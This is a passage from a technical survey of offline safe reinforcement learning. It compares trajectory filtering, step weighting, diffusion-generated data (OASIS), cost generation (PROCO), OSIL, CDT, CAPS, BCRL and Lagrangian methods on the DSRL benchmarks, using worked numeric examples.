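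Weights based on the true step cost did worse than weights based on learned values. On HalfCheetah, with a cost limit of 20, the true-cost weights led to a cost of 235, more than twice that of an unweighted clone. The paper attributes this to the true cost staying at 0 until a violation occurs, while the learned values also fall in the states that lead up to one.

This count makes the learned values look better than they were, because a robot that barely moves easily keeps to a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, they kept the cost at 0, but the return was only 544, compared with 2,170 for BC-Safe. They also lost most of the reward on Hopper and Swimmer.

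Policies cloned from only the truly safe trajectories met the limit on eight of the nine tasks, all but Swimmer. In a separate test on seven tasks where such a clone was safe, adding step weights made it exceed the limit on five. Poor data selection can't explain these failures, because the clone learned only from safe trajectories. The failures are consistent with the earlier finding that clones of short safe segments usually exceed the limit.

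### How far the claim extends

The table's fifth row weakens the general claim. In that test, the researchers trained a value model on the true future costs and used a second model, which predicts the next state, to compare possible actions. On Ant, the resulting policy had a return of 2,881 and a cost of 5, compared with 2,871 and 6 for BC-Safe. The two methods were also close on Walker2d and Hopper. Much of the failure with exact values may therefore come from rating states alone, which gives little information about which action to take, whereas FAWAC's estimates compare actions.

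The temperature also matters. Before running further tests, the researchers predicted that no temperature or weight cap they tried would meet the cost limit of 25 on three Goal tasks. They were right about CarGoal2, where the cost never fell below 29, and PointGoal2, where it never fell below 41. On PointGoal1, however, lowering the temperature from 3 to 0.3 reduced the cost from 30.5 to 22.1, with a return of 14.3, while BC-Safe had a cost of 12.6 and a return of 10.4. The step-weighted policy is better if the aim is the highest reward within the limit, although *Certified Safety Curation* stresses the thinner safety margin of step weights. One setting also met the limit on Swimmer, with a cost of 14 and nearly the same return as BC-Safe, whose cost was 37. The Swimmer result is based on three seeds and varied widely between them.

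The corridor argument is also less damaging to FAWAC than it first appears. With ν = 20 and β = 2, a difference of 1 in expected cost gives a weight ratio of e^10, or about 22,000. If the implementation doesn't cap the weights and the rewards are equal, that ratio gives a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. The proof also assumes a cost limit of 0. If the limit is instead an average of 20 over 1,000 steps, the clone may take the risky action 2% of the time, which requires a weight ratio W of only about 15.5.

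FAWAC's results don't refute the claim, though. None of its six tasks is among the nine, and BulletSafetyGym's episodes are shorter than SafetyGymnasium's, which by the corridor argument makes step weights easier to use. Neither paper tests FAWAC on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2, where every step-weighting method in *Certified Safety Curation* failed and BC-Safe stayed within the limit.

Copying whole safe trajectories is therefore the better-supported choice for long navigation tasks. Step weights are worth trying for shorter tasks, or when the safe trajectories earn too little reward, provided that the cost estimates distinguish between actions and the designer can safely test several temperatures.

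## What if few recorded trajectories are both safe and rewarding?

A filter can select good trajectories only if the dataset contains some. Suppose a delivery company records only its fastest drivers, who nearly always exceed the cost limit. The few drives within the limit may be the ones that met no traffic. This is an example of the safe dataset mismatch that Yao and colleagues describe. A policy kept close to its data repeats the violations in tempting data or earns the low reward of conservative data.

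### Why no threshold can fill an empty corner

The trajectories we want have high return and low cost. Filters and weights change how often a clone follows each recorded trajectory, but they don't add new trajectories. The table shows the best a perfect clone could do under a cost limit of 20 when trained on different parts of the five-trajectory example.

| Recorded (R, C) | Best mixture within the limit | Average return | Average cost |
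|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 60), (8, 35) | None, because the average cost is at least 35 | – | – |
| (4, 8), (2, 0) | Always (4, 8) | 4 | 8 |
| (10, 60), (8, 35), (2, 0) | 4 parts (8, 35) to 3 parts (2, 0) | 5.4 | 20 |
| All five | 15 parts (6, 18) to 2 parts (8, 35) | 6.2 | 20 |

The third dataset has trajectories above and below the cost limit, but none is both safe and rewarding. Its best mixture meets the limit on average only by alternating between safe, low-reward episodes and unsafe ones, and four in seven episodes have a cost of 35.

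Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the distribution of trajectories that a designer would like to sample from as

p*(τ) ∝ p_β(τ) × 1[C(τ) ≤ κ] × exp(λR(τ))

where p_β(τ) is the probability of the trajectory in the recorded data. The middle factor is 1 for trajectories within the cost limit and 0 for the rest, and λ here sets how strongly the formula favours high returns. If p_β is 0 everywhere in the wanted corner, the product is 0 there too, whatever the designer chooses for κ and λ. Yao and colleagues likewise show that reweighting a dataset fails when the data it needs are absent.

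Generating new data faces the same obstacle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no algorithm can reliably infer the consequences of completely absent actions without additional assumptions. One plausible assumption is that the data contains good segments even when it has no trajectories that are good throughout. For example, if a 200-step drive with a cost of 35 is divided into ten 20-step segments, all its violations might fall in two of them. The other eight would then be fast and free of cost, and a generator could learn from them.

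### How OASIS generates new segments

OASIS, a method by Yao and colleagues, builds a new dataset from the recorded one before policy training starts. It does this with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data by gradually removing the noise.

To train such a model, the designer takes a recorded segment x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_k = √ᾱ_k × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) × ε

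The number ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level k rises. At ᾱ_k = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the segment plus 0.6 times the noise. The network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. Once it can do this at every level, it can start from pure noise and work back to a plausible segment.

OASIS also gives the network each segment's reward and cost, so that the network learns which kinds of behaviour go with which values. It then works as follows:

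1. The designer sets a target with high reward and low cost.
2. The diffusion model generates a sequence of states to match that target, beginning from a recorded state.
3. A second model infers the action that would lead from each state to the next.
4. Learned reward and cost models label each step.
5. An ordinary offline safe learner trains on the labelled segments.

The generator's output may not match the target. A common way to strengthen the target's influence, which Chen and colleagues use in their generator, is to run the network with and without the target and exaggerate the difference. If w is the strength, the combined prediction is (1 + w) times the prediction with the target minus w times the prediction without it. With w = 1, predictions of 0.3 with the target and 0.1 without it become 0.5.

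If a designer asks the network for the highest reward at zero cost and no recorded segment comes near that combination, the network has to extrapolate and may produce a segment that no car could drive.

### Results on tempting and conservative data

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on tempting data with a cost limit of 20 and three random seeds. They report that it earned high rewards while satisfying the limit and outperformed established offline methods. This result is consistent with mismatch being the problem, since the generated data change what the learner stays close to.

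The results on conservative data appear only as a chart, which makes the size of any gain harder to judge. Success on tempting data is also weak evidence about conservative data, because the generator only has to find the harmless parts of rewarding drives in tempting data, while in conservative data it has to find rewarding behaviour that timid drivers may never have shown.

OASIS needed very little generated data, less than 2%, to train a good policy. This suggests that a small dataset of safe, high-reward trajectories can be more useful to the learner than a large dataset of other trajectories. But the diffusion model still has to learn from the recorded trajectories, and a designer who has recorded only a few can't expect it to learn as well.

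Another way to get more out of a few safe trajectories, besides generating new ones, is to change their recorded costs. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps all the safe trajectories and adjusts their costs to match a single limit. A model that learns to act for a given cost limit then has many examples for that limit. This preserves more variety than keeping only the most rewarding safe trajectories, but it adds no new behaviour to the data.

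### Wrong physics and wrong labels

Unlike a recorded segment, a generated one may contain states that don't follow from one another, or an inferred action that wouldn't produce the next state. A policy trained on such a segment could learn to expect a car to stop in a shorter distance than its brakes allow. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates data for an environment whose physics differ from those in most of its records. To limit these errors, it removes trajectories that fit the target environment's dynamics poorly, along with those that have low predicted returns. A model judges the fit, so the filter's reliability depends on that model's accuracy.

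A segment can also be physically possible but have the wrong cost label. Suppose the labelling model misses violations on 3% of the generated steps. A policy that reproduces those steps in the same proportion will average a cost of 30 over a 1,000-step episode, although the dataset shows a cost of 0. Asking for low-cost segments makes such errors more likely, because segments whose cost the model underestimates also appear to meet the request.

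Chen and colleagues found that the correlation between learned and true total costs was low and unstable on several DSRL tasks, which gives some reason to worry about such predictions. But they were studying classifiers that predict costs from still-noisy trajectories to steer a diffusion model. That is harder than labelling a finished segment, so the result doesn't show that OASIS's labels are equally poor.

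They also note that steering towards reward can raise cost. If high return and high cost occur together in the data, a model of return learns to give high scores to features that predict both. To counter this, they train the reward model on adjusted returns, subtracting a fixed penalty from any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which are the ones the agent will execute before planning again. The complete method met the limit on 36 of the 38 DSRL tasks. It generates plans while the agent is acting, so it can correct a bad plan a few steps later, whereas a bad segment generated by OASIS remains in the training set.

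Even correct generated segments may resemble the old data too closely. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) illustrates this with two rooms joined by a doorway. The dataset covers both rooms, including many states near the doorway, but no recorded trajectory passes through it. A generator that works only forwards from recorded states rarely crosses the doorway. *BiTrajDiff* generates both a possible future and a possible past for the same state, and joining the two can connect parts of trajectories that were never connected in the data. For a car, the missing connection might be slowing from a high speed in time for a bend.

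### When the unsafe experience is missing

Recorded data can just as easily lack unsafe trajectories. If a supervisor stops a robot whenever it nears an obstacle, the record contains no collisions. But it does contain states from which the robot could not have avoided a collision without the supervisor, and nothing in the data marks them as dangerous.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generate the missing violations. Their method, PROCO, gives a language model a written description of the safety rule and asks for a cost function stricter than the rule. They check the function on 100 unsafe samples, all of which it should catch, and measure how many safe samples it marks as unsafe. If either result is unsatisfactory, the language model tries again.

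PROCO also learns a model of the environment's dynamics. Starting from recorded states, it simulates short continuations with some random variation in the actions, and keeps only those that end in a violation. It trains a value function on these to recognise states from which no policy can stay safe. Because the simulated states may be wrong, PROCO uses several dynamics models and relies on the most pessimistic one.

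Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks after removing all unsafe data from the training sets. They added PROCO to three existing methods. Each pair below is the average normalized reward and cost, where a normalized cost of 1 corresponds to a raw cost of 10.

| Base method | Alone | With PROCO | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 0, then 15 |
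| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 1, then 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 2, then 8 |

Behaviour cloning exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks, although its training data contained no violations. The generated warnings made the other methods safer but cut their reward by at least half. Part of that loss occurs because PROCO aims for no violations, while the test allows a few. On CarGoal1, for example, FISOR with PROCO used only 2% of the violations allowed, and its reward fell from 0.75 to 0.13.

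PROCO normally uses simulated data only to learn about danger, and learns about reward and actions from the recorded data. In one ablation, Xue and colleagues used all the simulated data for everything. The policy stayed safe but lost much of its reward, which they attribute to accumulated model errors. This result is directly relevant to OASIS, which takes the riskier approach of training the whole policy on generated segments.

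Longer simulations made the policies less safe on the navigation tasks, which are harder to model, but made little difference on the velocity tasks, where the dynamics model was fairly accurate. A designer whose data already includes real violations has less need for simulation. When only part of DSRL's unsafe data was restored, adding PROCO to FISOR still made the policies much safer. When all of it was restored, adding PROCO improved safety but reduced reward somewhat.

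### Data without rewards or costs

OASIS sets its targets and trains its labelling models using recorded rewards and costs, but many driving logs have neither. *OSIL* (offline safe imitation learning) instead uses a few non-preferred trajectories, which achieved a high return but broke the rules by a wide margin, and a large unlabelled set of high-return trajectories with any level of cost.

In the experiments, the researchers drew 50 non-preferred trajectories per task from the 30% of rewarding DSRL trajectories with the highest cost, then removed all the labels. The non-preferred trajectories sometimes had a much higher mean cost than the unlabelled ones. The means were 616 and 125 for Walker2d, and 84 and 39 for PointGoal1.

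OSIL first learns a cost model that gives every state-action pair a number between 0 and 1. Let Ĉ(τ) be the discounted sum of these numbers along a short segment of a trajectory. Training compares a non-preferred segment τ_N with an unlabelled one τ_U and computes

p = exp(Ĉ(τ_N)) / (exp(Ĉ(τ_N)) + exp(Ĉ(τ_U)))

The loss is −ln p. If both sums are 1, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Raising the non-preferred sum to 2 makes p 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Ordinary lane-keeping appears in both sets, so scoring it highly doesn't lower the loss, and the model should learn to give high scores to whatever is more common in the bad drives. Some comparisons are unfair because an unlabelled drive may be just as dangerous, but the model can still learn if the unlabelled drives are less dangerous on average.

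A second loss trains the model to represent steps from the same five-step segment similarly. Policies trained without this loss generally had higher costs, except on Swimmer.

### How OSIL balances imitation against inferred cost

The policy then minimizes

−E[log π(a|s)] + α E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))]

The first term is behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data. In the second, Q estimates the future inferred cost of the policy's action in a starting state s₀. There is no reward term because the method assumes the unlabelled trajectories are already rewarding, so staying close to them should keep the return high. *OSIL* supports this with a loose lower bound on return. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the bound allows a loss of 200 times the largest advantage of any action, multiplied by the square root of the largest divergence between the two policies.

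The coefficient α decides how much the inferred cost matters:

α = ᾱ / E[exp(Q(s₀, a₀) − Q(s₀, π(s₀)))]

Here a₀ is the recorded action and ᾱ is a constant that the designer sets (unrelated to the diffusion model's ᾱ_k). If the estimated cost of the policy's actions is 1 higher than that of the recorded ones, α is about 2.7ᾱ and safety gets more weight. If it is 1 lower, α is about 0.37ᾱ and imitation gets more weight.

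This formula doesn't include the cost limit κ. The Lagrangian method raises its penalty when the policy exceeds a limit, while OSIL raises it when the policy appears more dangerous than the data. A designer can't specify a target average cost, such as 20, because the inferred cost has no fixed relation to the true one. The designer can adjust only ᾱ, and results on PointCircle2 were sensitive to its value, though the adaptive coefficient led to lower costs than a fixed one.

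### OSIL's results and where it fails

*OSIL* tests its method on three velocity and three navigation tasks, with five seeds each. The method was nearly 2.8 times as good on safety as the best alternative, averaged over all six tasks, while keeping a high return. The alternatives included SafeDICE, plain cloning of the unlabelled data, and a method that learned to prefer unlabelled trajectories to non-preferred ones.

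The scale makes that ratio hard to interpret. In these experiments, a normalized cost of 0 is the cost of a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true labels, and 1 is the highest possible cost in an episode. If those costs were 20 and 220, normalized costs of 0.10 and 0.28 would be raw costs of 40 and 76. The second is 2.8 times the first on the normalized scale but only about 1.9 times the first in raw cost, and both would exceed a limit of 20.

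The inferred costs were fairly good substitutes for the true costs. Using the true costs instead made almost no difference on the velocity tasks, but gave better results on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the inferred costs led to low-cost policies that earned less reward, so the cost model was probably treating some harmless behaviour as dangerous.

OSIL's performance on PointCircle2 declined gradually as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5. It also declined as ordinary trajectories replaced more of them, but OSIL still outperformed the alternatives when 20% were mislabelled in this way.

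None of the methods, including OSIL, learned a safe policy on the two tasks tested when the non-preferred examples had low returns as well as high costs and the unlabelled set contained both rewarding and unrewarding behaviour. A car can earn a low return by standing still, circling or driving the wrong way, and a few examples can't cover all of these. The designer's examples also don't show which fault to avoid. OSIL therefore suits tempting data, where nearly every trajectory is worth imitating except for its violations. On conservative data, it would have no way to learn that the policy should earn more.

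## Can the balance be chosen after training?

A filter or a weight fixes the balance between reward and cost during training. If a delivery company trains its cars for a cost limit of 20 and later wants a limit of 5 near schools, it has to filter the data again and train a second policy.

An alternative is to train the model on every trajectory, with each one labelled by its return and cost. The unsafe drives stay in the data, labelled with their high costs. At deployment, the designer requests a return and a cost, and the model chooses actions that went with similar returns and costs in the data. In the five-trajectory example, requesting a return of 6 and a cost of 18 should produce behaviour like the (6, 18) trajectory, and requesting a return of 8 and a cost of 35 should produce behaviour like the (8, 35) trajectory.

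### How the Constrained Decision Transformer works

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built CDT on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action in a sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. For each of the last few steps, CDT receives four inputs:

- the remaining return, R_t
- the remaining cost, C_t
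- the state
- the action (except for the current step, where CDT has to predict it)

During training, R_t and C_t are the sums of the rewards and costs in the recorded trajectory from step t to its end. The network learns to assign high probability to the recorded action given these inputs, so the method is still behaviour cloning, with two extra inputs and a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

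At deployment, the designer sets R_1 and C_1. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost that the agent has just received:

R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t and C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t

If the designer requests a return of 80 and a cost of 10, and the first 100 steps earn a return of 30 at a cost of 4, the request for the rest of the episode becomes a return of 50 and a cost of 6. Without this update, the model would control a car that had used up its allowed cost as if it had just set off.

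Liu and colleagues tested whether one trained model, CDT, could follow different cost requests. Its actual cost rose and fell with the requested cost and stayed below it. When they requested more cost than any recorded trajectory had, the actual cost levelled off. They compared CDT with a simpler behaviour-cloning policy whose only inputs were the state and the requested total cost. Beyond the recorded range, that policy's cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on the others.

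### Requests that the data can't satisfy

A designer who does not know the highest return available at a given cost may ask for too much. In the five-trajectory example, no trajectory has a return of 9 and a cost of at most 20. A model asked for that combination could behave like (10, 60), which is close to the requested return, or like (6, 18), which is close to the requested cost. Ordinary training does not favor the second, safer behavior.

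CDT adds relabelled copies of safe trajectories to the data to teach this preference:

1. Pick a cost at random between the lowest and highest in the data.
2. Pick a return above the highest one recorded at that cost.
3. Find the trajectory with the highest return among those whose cost is no higher than the chosen cost.
4. Copy it, change its starting labels to the chosen return and cost, and shift its later labels by the same amounts.

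For the request (9, 20), the method copies the trajectory (6, 18) and adds 3 to every remaining return and 2 to every remaining cost. A step labelled (4, 10) becomes (7, 12). The actions don't change, so the model learns to respond to an excessive request with the best safe trajectory. A lucky drive could distort step 3 of the method, so the implementation removes outliers first.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle, with a cost limit of 10. CDT stayed within the limit on all five, with an average normalized reward of 0.83 and an average normalized cost of 0.72. When trained without the relabelled copies, it exceeded the limit on all five, and the averages were 0.85 for reward and 1.54 for cost. A Decision Transformer with the extra cost input but none of CDT's other changes had an average normalized cost of 4.42.

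The ablation also replaced CDT's random choice among likely actions with a single predicted action, which raised the average cost to 4.55. Most of that increase came from one task, CarRun, where the cost was 17.53, while the other four tasks averaged 1.30.

BC-Safe also stayed within the limit on all five tasks, but its average reward was 0.71. It trailed CDT most on the task of running a drone between two boundaries, where it earned 0.33 and CDT earned 0.64.

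### Why a request is not a guarantee

CDT did less well on the full DSRL benchmark. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) lists its average reward and cost as 0.54 and 1.06 in SafetyGymnasium, 0.68 and 1.04 in BulletSafetyGym, and 0.42 and 0.80 in MetaDrive. CDT exceeded the limit on 17 of the 38 tasks, compared with 7 for BC-Safe in the 2023 results. It earned more reward than BC-Safe in all three simulators, and a single CDT model serves every limit. But for a designer who needs to stay within the limit, BC-Safe was the better choice on most of the tasks where only one of the two methods did so.

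CDT takes the requested cost only as an input. The model is trained to predict recorded actions, and training never compares the cost of the model's own behaviour with the requested cost. Errors in copying those actions can therefore raise the cost, just as they do for BC-Safe.

The step-by-step update can make an error worse. If the agent incurs more cost than the designer requested, the remaining cost C_t falls below 0. No training example has a negative remaining cost, so the model has to extrapolate when safe behavior matters most. An agent that falls behind on reward has a similar problem, because its remaining return target stays high while the time left to earn it shrinks. The relabelled copies should help with such targets, but they can't cover every situation.

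The designer also has to choose a return to request. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) note that CDT's developers set these targets by hand for each environment without explaining how. When Chemingui and colleagues ran CDT themselves, the average reward in SafetyGymnasium was again 0.54, but the average cost was 1.66 instead of 1.06.

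### Switching between policies

Chemingui and colleagues' method, CAPS, checks estimated costs at every step instead of relying on a request. It trains one policy to maximize reward regardless of cost and another to minimize cost regardless of reward. Any further policies maximize a weighted combination of these two objectives.

CAPS also learns two value functions. Q_r(s, a) estimates the future reward after an action. Q_c(s, a) estimates the future cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the most cautious policy. At each state, every policy proposes an action, and CAPS chooses among them:

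1. Keep each action for which the cost so far plus Q_c(s, a) is at most κ.
2. Of these, take the action with the highest Q_r(s, a).
3. If no action passes the first test, take the one with the lowest Q_c(s, a).

Suppose a car has already incurred a cost of 12. The reward-maximizing policy would hold speed, with a Q_c of 7, and the cautious policy would brake, with a Q_c of 2, so the expected total costs are 19 and 14. The designer can change which action the car takes by changing only the limit, κ. If κ is 20, both actions pass and the car holds its speed. If κ is 15, only braking passes, so the car brakes. If κ is 13, neither action passes and the car still brakes.

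An action passes the check if cautious driving afterwards could still keep the total within the limit. The car may therefore drive fast until its allowance is nearly gone and then drive cautiously for the rest of the episode. Choosing by Q_r is also only a rule of thumb, because Q_r is based on the assumption that the car will keep maximizing reward, which later checks may prevent.

The method depends on accurate cost estimates. Chemingui and colleagues proved that if Q_c is exact and the cautious policy can meet the limit from the start, the expected total cost is at most

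κ + Tε

where T is the number of steps. To find ε, take the lowest achievable future cost in each state that could follow a given action. The largest difference between these costs, over all actions and steps, is ε. In a fully predictable environment, ε is 0 and the limit holds exactly. With an ε of only 0.05, however, an episode of 1,000 steps could add 50 to the bound, which makes it useless for a limit of 20.

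Training takes two full runs of an ordinary offline algorithm, one for reward and one for cost. The researchers tried two algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC. In the IQL version, CAPS extracts its policies by weighting individual recorded steps, as FAWAC does, and all the policies share most of one network. Sharing mattered more for SAC+BC, where it raised the reward on the Ant velocity task from −0.78 to 0.89.

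### How CAPS performs as the limit changes

On DSRL's 38 tasks, CAPS with IQL met the cost limit on 34 and had the highest reward of the safe methods on 18 of those. CAPS with SAC+BC met the limit on 30 tasks. CDT met it on 18 according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 19.

The comparison leaves out BC-Safe. CAPS with IQL met the limit on three more tasks than BC-Safe did in its 2023 results. It also earned slightly more reward in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, and twice as much in MetaDrive. These figures come from different studies, but they suggest that CAPS can match separately trained clones without a new policy for each limit.

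Two policies did nearly as well as four or eight. With two, four and eight policies, the IQL version met the limit on 34, 35 and 32 tasks, and the SAC+BC version on 30, 32 and 33. Average rewards in SafetyGymnasium stayed between 0.34 and 0.37. Chemingui and colleagues chose two because the designer then doesn't have to set any reward-cost weights.

Each model was also tested at a range of limits. The table shows on how many of the 38 tasks each method was safe.

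| Limit in SafetyGymnasium / elsewhere | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

The second row uses the benchmark's strictest limits, under which CAPS with IQL was safe on only 28 tasks. The headline figure of 34 averages over three limits, so it leaves out some failures. When the strictest limits were halved, CAPS with IQL was safe on fewer than half of the tasks. CDT may have been at a disadvantage in the first row, because the researchers had to extrapolate its return targets.

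In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues measure how strongly a limit conflicts with reward by subtracting the highest recorded return at or above the limit from the highest return within it. In the five-trajectory example, the result is −2 for a limit of 35, −4 for a limit of 20 and −8 for a limit of 5. They conjecture that, within one task, a lower number means a harder problem. In support, they found that ordinary offline algorithms became much safer when the data no longer contained the high-reward trajectories over the limit.

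### Tracking the budget when outcomes are random

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, uses one policy that takes the state and a remaining budget, δ, as inputs. The policy can take an action only if Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost after taking it, is at most δ. CDT and CAPS update the budget by subtracting each cost as it occurs. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this is enough in a predictable environment, but it can fail when the same action may have different outcomes.

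Suppose a car with a cost budget of 10 turns onto a road that is busy half of the time. The most careful driving incurs a cost of 14 when the road is busy and 2 when it is clear. The average is 8, so the turn fits the budget. The turn itself adds no cost, so subtracting the cost so far leaves a budget of 10 in both cases. The car can't avoid a cost of 14 when the road is busy, and it may incur up to 10 when the road is clear. Its average cost can therefore reach 12, which is over the budget.

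BCRL updates the budget as follows:

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ

Here V_C(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Ignoring discounting, the car has 10 − 8 = 2 to spare when it turns. Its new budget is 14 + 2 = 16 on the busy road and 2 + 2 = 4 on the clear one. These budgets average 10. By design, the car can exceed 10 on busy days, so the method suits a limit on average cost but not one on every episode.

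If the cost estimates are exact and some policy can meet the limit on average discounted cost, every policy that takes only allowed actions meets it. Restricting the policy to these actions may also rule out some safe policies. In a small grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the best safe policy exactly, BCRL earned slightly less reward than that policy when movements were noisy and came closer to it as the noise decreased.

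BCRL first learns the cost estimates without using rewards. It then pairs each recorded step with random budgets no smaller than the step's estimated future cost, Q_C(s, a), and trains an ordinary offline algorithm to maximize reward on these pairs. A step with an estimated future cost of 12 may appear with a budget of 15 or 50, but never 5. Lower budgets therefore filter out more steps, but every recorded step is still used with budgets that cover its estimated cost.

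BCRL relies on the offline algorithm staying close to the pairs in its training data, with no separate penalty for choosing a disallowed action. The trained policy can make copying errors as well as cost-estimation errors, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

### The 2026 comparisons

Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with CDT, CAPS and two other methods that can change limits without retraining. The table gives average normalized reward and cost, and counts from their task-by-task results.

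| Simulator | CAPS reward / cost | BCRL reward / cost | Tasks within the limit: CDT, CAPS, BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 9, 18 and 21 of 21 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 5, 7 and 8 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 7, 9 and 9 of 9 |

BCRL stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks and had the highest reward among the safe methods on 16. In MetaDrive, it earned almost twice as much reward as CAPS by using more of the allowed cost. In the other two simulators, it earned about the same reward as CAPS but was safe on four more tasks.

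Like the CAPS figure of 34, this count may not reflect failures at the strictest limit. BCRL stayed safe on the four Button tasks but achieved almost nothing, with an average reward of about −0.02, slightly below the lowest return in the data.

Brahmanage and Kumar used the new budget update in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym. They used simple subtraction in MetaDrive, which they describe as deterministic. Simple subtraction also kept every task in the first two simulators within the limit on average, with slightly lower rewards. The new update has a stronger theoretical basis for random environments, but these benchmarks give only modest evidence that it is needed.

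They also trained BCRL on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In simulated tests on the most crowded routes, BCRL reached its destination 88% of the time and had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains. CAPS had a close-encounter rate of 23% but reached its destination only 73% of the time. The other ships followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the simulated one, so the encounter rates may not carry over to real traffic.

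Methods that take a cost limit at deployment still need training data with a range of costs. When Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data, CDT and CAPS were each safe on only one of the 17 tasks, and CDT's average raw cost was about 78. Every remaining cost label was 0, so CDT had no examples of how behaviour should change with the requested cost. Xue and colleagues didn't test BCRL, but it learns its cost estimates from the same kind of labels. If every label were 0, the correct estimate for every recorded action would also be 0, and any budget would allow all of those actions.

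## Must restricting experience cost reward?

A cost limit always rules out some high-reward policies, but deleting unsafe data can lose more reward than the limit requires. In the five-trajectory example, BC-Safe has a return of 4, while the best mixture within the limit of 20 has a return of about 6.2. The main alternative is to keep all the data and penalize the policy for cost during training, using the Lagrange multiplier λ from the first section as the penalty per unit of cost.

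### A price that follows the policy

After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price from the policy's average cost, C:

λ ← max{0, λ + ν(C − κ)}

The step size ν sets how quickly the price moves, and the price never drops below 0.

Suppose the learner can follow any of the five trajectories and always picks the one with the highest R − λC. With κ = 20 and ν = 0.003, the first three updates are:

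| Update | Price before | Trajectory chosen | C − κ | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (10, 60) | +40 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.120 | (6, 18) | −2 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.114 | (8, 35) | +15 | 0.159 |

At a penalty weight of 0.12, trajectory (6, 18) scores 3.84 and (8, 35) scores 3.80, so the learner picks the safer one. A slightly lower weight reverses the order. The weight then keeps moving around 2/17 (about 0.118), where the two trajectories score the same. Over many rounds, the learner picks (6, 18) fifteen times for every two times it picks (8, 35). This mixture gives the highest reward possible within the limit, so the penalty reduces reward no more than the limit itself does.

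However, the mixture is only an average over rounds. If training stops after a round in which the learner chose (8, 35), the designer gets a policy with a cost of 35.

### Why policies swing between risky and timid

In the example, the learner responds to a new penalty at once, and the algorithm immediately measures the resulting cost. A real policy needs many training steps to adapt, so the algorithm often sets the penalty based on out-of-date behaviour.

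Suppose the learner has been following (10, 60) for some time and each update uses the cost from two updates earlier. The first three updates all use a cost of 60, which raises the multiplier on cost to 0.36. The learner switches to (2, 0) and stays there for four rounds. By the time the low costs enter the updates, the multiplier is far too high, and they then lower it too far. After the ninth update it is 0.078, and the learner returns to (10, 60). A smaller step size would reduce these swings, but the multiplier would respond more slowly to a violation.

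An online learner can measure its cost, but an offline learner has to estimate it from recorded data, and errors in the estimate distort the penalty weight. Suppose the cost limit is 20. If the estimate is half the true cost, the weight stops rising once the true cost falls to 40. If the estimate is double the true cost, the weight keeps rising until the true cost falls to 10. Errors that change from round to round also move the weight even when the behaviour hasn't changed.

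*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports both kinds of failure for BEAR-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to an ordinary offline algorithm. BEAR-Lag was tested on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 5. It exceeded the limit on seven of them, and its cost on BallRun was 18.6 times the limit. On the eighth, AntRun, it incurred no cost but earned a normalized reward of only 0.02. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the multiplier was oscillating during training or had settled at the wrong value.

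### Choosing from a list of prices

The method in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, O3SRL, replaces the continuous price with a short list, usually five prices between 0 and 5. In each round it does the following:

1. Draw a price λ from the list according to the current probabilities.
2. Replace every recorded reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), where c is the cost of that step and γ is the discount factor.
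3. Train the policy on the new rewards for ten steps of an ordinary offline algorithm.
4. Estimate the policy's value under the new rewards, and make the price less likely if the value is high.

The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the limit κ over the episode. With κ = 5 and γ = 0.99, it allows 0.05 per step.

Step 4 favors whichever λ gives the lowest value, which has the same effect as the usual update. The value is roughly the policy's return minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. When the policy is over the limit, the highest λ gives the lowest value, so high λs become more likely. When it is under the limit, a λ of 0 gives the lowest value, so low λs become more likely. The rule comes from EXP3, an algorithm for choosing among options whose payoffs are known only after trying them.

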